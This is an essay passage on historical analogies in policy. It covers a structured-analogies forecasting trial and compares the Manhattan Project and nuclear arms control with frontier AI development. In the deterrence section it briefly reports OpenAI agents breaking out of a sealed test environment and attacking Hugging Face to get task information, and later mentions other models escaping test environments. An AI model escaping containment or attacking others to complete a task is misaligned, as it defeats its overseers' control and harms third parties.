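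Allison's cases support the modest claim that rivalries of this kind have often, but not always, ended in war. They are also a useful source of comparisons other than 1914, but they do not supply a probability of war between the United States and China.

### A trial of structured analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, tested a method that falls between using a single precedent and using a full reference class. An expert lists as many similar cases as he can, describes how each resembles and differs from the present one, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. He then matches each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator, not the expert, takes the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast.

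Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, compared this method with experts' unaided judgement on eight real conflicts. They recruited the experts through mailing lists on conflict and forecasting, and gave them descriptions of no more than two pages, disguised where necessary, with three to six possible outcomes. They threw out eight answers because the expert had recognised the conflict. Five people who knew what had really happened rated how closely each option matched it, and a forecast was correct if it picked the option with the highest median rating. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts:

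| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Sit-in by artists who wanted state support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Pay dispute in professional sport | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Proposed deal with a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
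| Two states in dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The unaided experts did little better than someone picking at random. The method did better than they did in seven of the eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong report a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.04, so chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about one time in 25. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the method doing worse, would give about 0.08. Only the dispute over the dam concerned foreign policy. It also produced the largest gain, but that gain comes from 20 forecasts, and without the dispute the method averages 39 per cent and the unaided experts 29 per cent.

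Most of the benefit came from experts who could think of several cases. Experts who supplied two or more analogies forecast correctly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who supplied one and 34 per cent for those who tried the method but could think of none. A single analogy added very little, even after the expert had carefully listed its similarities and differences. When experts had two or more analogies and knew the most similar one from their own life or that of someone close to them, the figure rose to 60 per cent, though this is based on only 23 forecasts.

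Those comparisons may partly reflect differences between the experts who used each method. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, which they thought unnecessary, and the longer questionnaire attracted fewer replies. Experts willing to complete it may have been more diligent, and those who recalled three similar takeovers may have known more about takeovers. It is some reassurance that longer experience did not improve results, as specialists with five or more years' experience did slightly worse than the rest.

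The administrator's rule also improved accuracy. When experts made their own forecasts after filling in the form, they were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rule. In 22 cases an expert's forecast contradicted his own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Pooling all 210 analogies did not help, as four ways of doing so gave only 39 or 40 per cent. This result counts against the assumption that more cases are always better, though the cases that experts happen to remember are not a proper reference class.

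Further work by the same researchers gives little support to some simpler remedies. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, found that unaided experts hardly did better than novices on these eight conflicts. Green also asked some novices, who had no real cases to count, to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would end in each way. This did not make them more accurate. Experts' confidence was no guide to accuracy either. Forecasts they felt sure about were right 28 per cent of the time, and those they doubted 41 per cent, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. A president who asks his advisers for odds will learn what they believe, but he should not assume that the most confident adviser is the best informed.

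### Applied history and its critics

Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson lead a movement called applied history, whose members start from a present problem and look for precedents. In 2016 the two men proposed a White House council of historical advisers. Neustadt and May's book is the movement's standard text. The Belfer Center's *Applied History*, a reading list of May 2026, recommends the sixteen rivalries alongside a warning that thinking historically mainly means asking better questions.

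The historian Joseph Stieb has cautioned policymakers against drawing many lessons from the past, because they so easily distort those lessons. Donato replies that officials will draw lessons whatever historians advise, so historians should help them do it more carefully. Like Neustadt and May, he cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case where careful use of history succeeded. But Kennedy's advisers weighed their analogies more than twenty years before Neustadt and May's book appeared. Neustadt and May also chose the case knowing that it had ended well, so it illustrates the habits they recommend but does not test them.

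Francis Gavin, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, wants officials to rely less on techniques. In *Thinking Historically* (2025) he argues for a "historical sensibility", and Donato quotes him calling it "less a method than a practice". Someone who has it knows how often events surprise the people living through them, and is slower to believe that any one precedent fits. This approach avoids the false precision of a checklist, but it is much harder to test, because researchers cannot instill a sensibility in half of a group and compare their forecasts with those of the other half.

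### Tested methods and busy officials

Structured analogies are the only one of these methods that researchers have tested on the outcomes of real conflicts, and that trial covered just eight. *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, a Wharton Magazine article by the method's inventors, claims that only two published methods have been proven to beat guessing about conflicts: structured analogies and having people act out the parties to a dispute. Experiments on everyday planning support the use of reference classes, but there is little evidence from diplomacy. Neustadt and May's exercises rest on good sense and well-told cases. In surveys, their former students said it was especially useful to trace an organisation's history before dealing with it, which shows that they liked the exercise but not that it improved their decisions.

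NASA put an outline of the exercises on its history website and told readers that even busy decision-makers could benefit from them, but few seem to have used them. Lack of time is the usual excuse, and a fair one in the first days of a crisis, but experts working alone took a median of only 30 minutes to complete the structured-analogies form. Finding the right experts and assembling the history of an issue take longer. After the discovery of the Soviet brigade in Cuba in 1979, intelligence officers spent weeks tracing it back to 1962. Donato proposes building the exercises into the planning process that army staffs already follow, so that someone is assigned to do them before a crisis starts.

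That would not help an official who is using an analogy to win an argument. His opponents can use a list of differences against him, and written odds can embarrass him later. George Ball did most of what Neustadt and May recommend when he set out the differences between Korea and Vietnam in a memorandum in October 1964. He later recalled that McNamara thought him imprudent for putting such doubts on paper. Johnson did not see the memorandum until the following February, after he had approved the bombing.

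## The Manhattan Project compared with the development of AI

The Manhattan Project is a good test case for the checks described above because historians know it in great detail. American officials have often compared AI development to it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the country race to obtain advanced AI through "a Manhattan Project-like program". Three months later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) quotes both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks nuclear weapons have become the leading analogy for AI, ahead of electricity and dozens of others.

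In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a plan to work with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia to build a federal AI platform for scientific research. The order describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to CAFE, which publishes legal commentary.

### What people want from the comparison

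The commission wanted the government to organise a crash programme. The Department of Energy instead described a race, writing in a post that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). Someone can accept one idea without the other, since a country might be in a race and still leave AI development to private companies.

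Others use the same history as a warning about scientists' responsibility. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' doubts and that a second such project could end in catastrophe. In November 1945, scientists who had worked on the bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They believed that people with technical training have an ethical obligation to see that others apply their work well.

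The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard is a closer match for an AI developer who fears what he is helping to build than J. Robert Oppenheimer, to whom commentators often compare the heads of AI companies. Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. He later urged the United States to work on a bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without giving Japan an informed chance to surrender.

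Truman never saw Szilard's petition, and Szilard had no control over the bomb. The head of an AI company, by contrast, can decide whether to release a model. Gibbons compares that power with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, although the harm from a released model would come later, through people who misuse it.

### What the United States built

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with Szilard, that told President Roosevelt a bomb might be possible. Little happened for three years. In July 1941 a British report, known as the MAUD report, described how to make a bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his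 scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade the Americans to act. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942.

In the next three years the government spent more than 100 times as much on the project as in the previous three. By August 1945 the total was $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices, which was no more than the cost of nine days of the war. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP. Some 125,000 people were working on the project in June 1944, and about half a million worked on it at some point.

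Most of the Manhattan Project's money paid for factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, received 60 per cent of the money. Los Alamos and other research received about 8 per cent. The Army tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

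### How frontier AI differs

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. The main differences look like this:

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The Army and its contractors | Competing private companies |
| Money | Federal funds, hidden from most of Congress | Company profits, investors and loans |
| Customer | The American government | Businesses, individuals and governments |
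| Product | A bomb to use before the war ended | General models with many uses |
| Sign of success | A nuclear explosion | No agreed test |
| Access | Secret until Hiroshima | Companies sell access to many models and publish some |
| Reason for haste | Fear of a German bomb, then the war with Japan | Commercial competition and rivalry with China |

Of the differences between the Manhattan Project and AI development, funding has changed most. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written by Martin and Halina in about 2019, said that no AI project came close to the bomb's budget and that a country could probably raise such sums only in wartime. Private companies have since proved this wrong. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of GDP that would equal roughly $125 billion a year in today's American economy. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest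 several times that in 2026, much of it in data centres. Nobody directs this money towards a single goal, because the companies are rivals and have customers to serve, but a shortage of money is no longer a good argument for a crash programme.

Martin and Halina's point about the finish line has held up better. The test in New Mexico showed clearly that the bomb worked. Researchers still disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a government that promised to reach it first would have trouble proving that it had.

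Martin and Halina also argue that the bomb rested on half a century of physics, while nobody understands the principles of intelligence. But *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, claims that the AI race relies on known mathematics and designs. This is partly right, because companies have improved their models enormously by adding data and computing power, which is closer to the engineering at Oak Ridge than Martin and Halina expected. However, developers cannot reliably calculate what a larger model will be able to do, whereas the MAUD report, four years in advance, predicted the force of a uranium bomb to within a factor of four. The report did underestimate the cost of the plants more than fortyfold.

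In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a *Financial Times* column, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks the political economy matters most. He describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI came out of the private business of search engines and advertising and now depends on Wall Street. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe, people suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies. Tooze also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but the danger to civilisation arrived only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

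Private firms also did much of the wartime work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the plant and the bombs. CAFE notes that under the Genesis Mission, the partnerships will form before officials settle who owns the results and who may sell them. It also objects that Roosevelt hid his project from most of Congress during a declared war, while Trump has applied the comparison to a peacetime programme that Congress did not authorise.

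### The case for a second project

In a CSIS article, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen use the analogy mainly as a lesson in logistics. They point out that the Army built whole towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years, supplied them with power and water, and guarded them. They want the Army to speed up contracts for data centres and power stations, lend engineers from the reserves, and help companies keep out spies. They concede that AI needs a large network of firms more than it needs secluded laboratories.

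An Army general has an interest in finding work for the Army, but this lesson holds despite most of the differences in the table, because a data centre needs electricity and guards no matter who owns it. Kwon and Jensen still have to show that companies cannot build fast enough without soldiers. Their proposal also drops much of what made the Manhattan Project distinctive, including the single owner and the isolated scientists, so it is closer to ordinary public support for an industry.

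Other advocates draw a different lesson from the same project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the bomb to talent and steady research funding, and warns that China is learning from this while the United States forgets it. Ord's history supports the claim about talent. Money could buy factories but could not produce more first-rate physicists within six years, and the United States had so many partly because Hitler had driven them out of Europe. An official who drew this lesson would put visas and university budgets ahead of data centres. The history fits the claim about steady funding less well, since the American programme received very little money for three years and then a great deal.

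### The race with Germany

The fear of a German bomb that started the project was reasonable. German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, four months before Einstein's letter. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* recounts that until 1942 the Americans mostly believed they were catching up. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. That same month German leaders decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and afterwards their scientists did little more than small-scale reactor research.

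The Allies took more than two years to become sure of this. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat that conclusion as final while other explanations remained possible. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race, and in June he told some of them that it had been in one. The Alsos Mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to inspect German laboratories, examined captured papers that autumn. In November its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, decided that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time" (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*).

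According to Ord's figures, the government spent 51 per cent of the money in 1944 alone, so more than half of the spending came after the British had reached their conclusion.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he recalled reaching Los Alamos in early 1944, seeing how much effort the work took, and realising that Germany was very unlikely to build a bomb. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In March, by his own account, he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. He published this story four decades later, in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). Rotblat left Los Alamos before Christmas 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb effort. He was the only scientist to leave for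 that reason, and the CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few of the others questioned whether to go on.

After the war, Einstein said that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord nevertheless thinks racing was a reasonable way to keep Hitler from having the only bomb. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a bomb programme. Its physicists also reached an important stage in reactor research in April 1942, three months before the Americans. But Ord adds that signs of the American effort spurred the Germans on slightly, which increased the danger that effort was meant to counter.

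Groves could also defend his caution, since a mistake might have led to the destruction of London. But he was wrong never to set out what evidence would satisfy him. Russell Alexander's question about the swine flu vaccine, what new fact would change your mind, would have been worth asking in January 1944.

It is also a good question for officials who now speak of a race with China. CAFE suggests that China may be running a different race, by putting AI into factories and giving its models away abroad while Americans concentrate on AGI. If so, the United States could again be hurrying to beat a rival that has chosen another goal. But the likeness to 1944 is limited, because Chinese companies do build powerful general models. They publish many of them, so Americans can test how good they are, which Groves could not do with his rival's work. Chinese leaders' intentions are harder to measure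 than the quality of these models.

### Secrecy and spies

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typed pages on the Anglo-American work, by one Soviet estimate. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. A summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow in September 1941, two months after the report was finished and at about the time American scientists first saw its findings. In March 1943 the Soviets learned that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, about two years after the Americans had isolated plutonium. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

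Ord estimates from delays like these that the key ideas of even an AI laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak within two months to two years. He concludes that developers have to do safety research while they build powerful AI, because their lead over rivals won't last long enough to make it safe afterwards.

Ord acknowledges the main objection, that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully and that it could recruit people who believed in communism. Fuchs and the other spies mostly refused money. Few scientists today are that committed to a foreign government, though employees might leak secrets for other reasons, and hackers do not need to recruit anyone.

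AI also differs from the bomb in what can be stolen. Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviets needed uranium, reactors and four more years. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting weights from foreign governments would take better security than anyone has yet achieved. Theft may therefore matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. Ord's estimate concerns ideas, so it is little help in judging how long a company could protect its weights.

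Secrecy also had successes that are hard to measure. In 1940 Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they had to bring from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But the Germans apparently missed a correct measurement that Soviet physicists published in an American journal that same year, so they might have missed Fermi's too.

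Other attempts at secrecy gave secrets away. The Soviets guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing. After Hiroshima, the U.S. government released a report on the project, then cut a sentence from a later edition about a problem that can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the cut.

Secrecy affected decisions at home, too. Roosevelt's advisers told the scientists not to discuss policy, and Ord considers this a serious mistake because the scientists had thought harder about a future arms race than the politicians had. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) blames post-war secrecy for inflated estimates of Soviet strength, which helped supporters of the hydrogen bomb win their case. Scholars of AI policy have not agreed on how to weigh these costs. Hatz's review of this literature, *The Nuclear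 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), cites one study that credits Szilard's efforts with limited or ambiguous success and another that warns that secrecy can damage internal debate and trust between countries.

### Could anyone have stopped the bomb?

If Rotblat's colleagues had left the project with him in December 1944, would there have been no atomic bombs in 1945? Tetlock and Belkin's criteria for counterfactuals, set out earlier, help to show what someone who answers yes must believe.

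The change is clear but large. In the middle of a war with Japan, hundreds of scientists would have had to do what only one did.

A walkout would also have affected the two bombs differently. The plutonium bomb relied on implosion, a very difficult inward explosion that the scientists had not yet perfected. Ord doubts that the bomb would have been ready in time without three particular experts, and losing them might have delayed the Nagasaki bombing by many months. The uranium bomb was simple to design, and the Army used it without a full test. Its progress depended mainly on the factories at Oak Ridge, where most workers did not know what they were making, so Hiroshima might still have been bombed on about the same date.

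A halt would have required an order from the president. Roosevelt might have given one, but neither country's conduct gives much reason to think so. The United States had begun the project for fear of a German bomb. Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended that threat, but work continued at full speed. That spring James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Germany had shelved its own bomb in 1942, but its work was then at an early stage and success looked distant. By late 1944 the Americans had built most of their plants and expected a bomb within months.

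A delay is easier to imagine earlier in the project. If Oliphant had not flown to the United States in 1941 and Briggs had kept the MAUD report in his safe for another six months, the bomb might not have been ready until early 1946, perhaps after the war with Japan had ended. This scenario needs only one change, and the first effects would have followed quickly. But another British visitor could have delivered the same message a few weeks later, making the delay trivial.

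A peacetime Congress could plausibly have refused to spend so much, and the Soviet Union, which greatly expanded its own programme only after Hiroshima, might have moved more slowly. But the claim that the world would have had no atomic bomb until after Stalin's death in 1953 depends on both of these developments and several others. It is safer to conclude that the project was easier to delay in 1941 than to stop in 1944.

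### One success in five attempts

Ord treats the development of the bomb as something of a natural experiment, because the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all tried to build one during the war. An analyst can compare these programmes instead of relying only on the one that succeeded. For instance, Britain and Germany both measured graphite wrongly, but Britain had an ally to correct the error. Such comparisons help an analyst judge which technical obstacles were serious and how much depended on a few people.

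All five programmes belonged to governments fighting in the same world war, so they cannot show how private companies behave in peacetime. The German programme is only one case, so it cannot show how often a feared rival turns out not to be racing. To estimate that, an analyst would need a list of cases in which people feared a rival was racing them, including those in which the rival really was close behind.

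After reviewing 43 works on nuclear history and AI, Hatz argues that many of the comparisons do not require the two technologies to be very similar. A historical case can supply useful concepts, serve as a warning about an approach that failed, as in Ord's work on espionage, or make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss. The commission's recommendation depends more on similarity, because a government that copies a programme needs the conditions that made it succeed.

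Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piece by piece for many uses, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. This comparison also has weaknesses, since some people fear that foreign AI systems will design weapons, and no one feared that of power stations. But an official who started from it would ask how to regulate many private suppliers, a question Groves never had to consider.

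## Nuclear deterrence and arms control as models for AI

In the decades after Hiroshima, governments deterred one another with nuclear weapons, sent inspectors to reactors and signed treaties to limit the weapons. Writers on AI have proposed versions of all three. Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw on this history.

Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for works in English that were mainly about AI governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or strategy. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in any depth, and works that made no recommendations. These exclusions make sense in a review of lessons, but they probably removed many short pieces by critics, so we cannot infer from the 43 works she included what scholars in general think of the comparison. She sorts the works by problem: the early control of a new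 technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

Copying a nuclear institution for AI requires the most similarity between the two cases. Borrowing a concept or a warning requires less, but a concept comes with assumptions, and a warning holds only if the cause of the old failure is present again. Using nuclear history to support bold proposals requires the least. For example, international ownership of advanced chips sounds less absurd to someone who knows that American officials once proposed it for uranium. Hatz classifies how authors use the analogy and does not test whether their policies would work.

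### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The doctrine of mutual assured destruction, or MAD, holds that if each side's nuclear weapons can survive a first strike, the near-certainty of retaliation will stop either side from attacking. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) credits it with limiting war between great powers since the late 1950s. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and it depends on five premises:

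1. A state that reached superintelligence first could dominate the others.
2. Its rivals would notice the attempt in time.
3. They could stop it, by cyberattack or by striking data centres.
4. They would be willing to do so.
5. A state that expected this would not make the attempt.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that any country's lead would last long enough for the first premise to hold. The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI systems may soon build better ones, so a small advantage would grow quickly. But Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader until its competitors' systems start improving themselves too. They add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, so even a very advanced AI might be unable to disarm China.

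A defender of MAIM can answer that leaders act on their fears. Arbel and Tokson partly agree. They warn that a state might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if it believed its rival was about to acquire a superweapon. They see this reaction as one of the dangers of an AI race, while Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a milder form of it to keep the peace.

The second and third premises reverse a condition of MAD. Nuclear weapons deter when they are hard to destroy, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to remain easy to find and wreck. A government could bury its data centres, spread the work over many sites or keep copies of a model elsewhere. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept both of them vulnerable, and a treaty could in principle keep data centres vulnerable too. But Seth Baum and colleagues (2022), whom Hatz also reviews, draw the opposite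 lesson from deterrence. They suggest that states should threaten to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure, which would protect the sites that MAIM needs to be exposed.

The two threats also differ in kind, since MAD threatens punishment while MAIM mainly threatens to make the attempt fail. Suppose a government values success at *G*, would lose *L* if a rival wrecked the project, and puts the chance of that at *p*. If holding back is worth zero, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative only when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). In a nuclear war the loss is the country itself. If that loss is 99 times as large as the gain from winning, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent should deter an attack. If the loss is a data centre worth a ninth of the gain, the rival's chance of wrecking the project has to be above 90 per cent. These figures are invented,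 but the gap between the two thresholds comes from the difference in what the government stands to lose. A rival could narrow the gap by threatening more than the data centre, at a greater risk of war.

For the fourth premise, earlier attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are a better reference class than MAD. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2010. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's programme before it had produced a bomb, but decided against it. These cases are too few to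 give a rate, but they offer little reason to expect one nuclear power to bomb another's data centres. A cyberattack is easier to imagine, though Stuxnet only delayed Iran's programme.

Deterrence also assumes that governments control their own weapons. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but either may start a fire by accident. Kluth thinks such comparisons fail when AI models become players themselves, because they may not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. Gibbons recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. If they had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, Beijing might have mistaken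 the accident for American sabotage.

### Inspectors, uranium and chips

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when asked how to regulate AI. The agency grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered countries nuclear technology if they did not use it for weapons. Governments report how much nuclear material they hold, and the agency's inspectors check the reports. The inspectors know roughly how much missing material would matter, because the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as about enough for a bomb.

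AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that no input to AI is as easy to withhold from others, and names computing power as the nearest counterpart. Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), in Hatz's summary, favour controlling chips because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, unlike data or algorithms. The comparison looks like this:

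| | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | A few countries enrich uranium or separate plutonium | A few companies make the best chips |
| Detection | Radiation | No radiation, though large data centres use a lot of power |
| Amount that matters | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as methods improve |
| Peaceful uses | Mostly electricity, medicine and research | Almost every industry |
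| Copying | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy a finished model |

The problem in the third row would affect inspectors within a few years. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and an agency that watched only the largest sites would miss it.

The last row shows a limit on what any chip control could achieve. Sastry and colleagues accept that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a trained model's weights. An agency could slow the training of a new model by counting chips, but could do much less about a model already published or stolen.

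Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No equivalent test exists for AI. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

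Mauricio Baker (2023), whose work Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful. He argues that verification could be as manageable as it has been under nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrated on chips and engineers prepared the methods early. Nobody has yet tried this in a rival's working data centre.

Better instruments may not be enough, because governments can disagree over how often to use them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. The IAEA has had failures even with material it can measure. It missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and it could not stop North Korea from expelling the agency's inspectors in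 2002 and testing a bomb four years later.

A government can regulate its own companies without waiting for a rival to agree. LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider this the harder and more urgent task in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*. Some works in Hatz's review recommend a rule from nuclear safety that requires developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit before going ahead. Hatz finds these works quite optimistic. They may be too optimistic, because engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves will fail but have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a new model will do something dangerous.

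### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. His version added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. On 30 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

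Hatz reports that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on early Cold War tensions, concern for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that a country will not accept an AI agreement that locks in its rival's lead.

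The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 complicates this lesson. It allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and barred all its other members from having them, yet nearly every country has joined. Boudreaux and colleagues explain that by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. The narrower lesson is that a great power will not accept a permanently inferior place, though it may help to impose one on smaller states. By this reasoning, a plan for AI that left China behind would fail, but one that the United States and China designed together to restrain everyone else might not.

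A fairer offer might not have succeeded in 1946 either. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and any workable plan would have brought foreign inspectors into a closed country. If Stalin would have refused every version, Baruch's additions did not cause the failure, and the episode is a poor guide to how generous an offer on AI would have to be. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn that it is difficult to learn from one case.

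Between 1944 and 1951, serious people considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive, because the atomic bomb had shocked them and they felt they were living through an international crisis. A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, argued that AI has had no comparable moment. Several companies had recently disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and had not done large-scale damage.

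### Is it an arms race?

Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed do not think AI competition as a whole is an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology used across most of the economy, not a weapon. Many do see a risk of an arms race in military uses of AI. Some prefer the term "technology race".

American officials are less careful with the term. The administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment (AI systems that do not quite do what people intend). Arbel and Tokson criticise this way of thinking on several grounds. AI competition has no finish line, and the leader's discoveries soon leak. OpenAI said little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it released it in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival four months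 later. Customers can also switch easily between companies' models, so an early market lead may not last.

The lack of a finish line is a good reason not to compare AI with the race to the Moon. It is a weaker objection to the term "arms race", because the superpowers' missile competition had no finish line either. The argument about leaks is stronger, although Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories and practical skill as well as ideas, and frontier AI also needs a lot of hardware.

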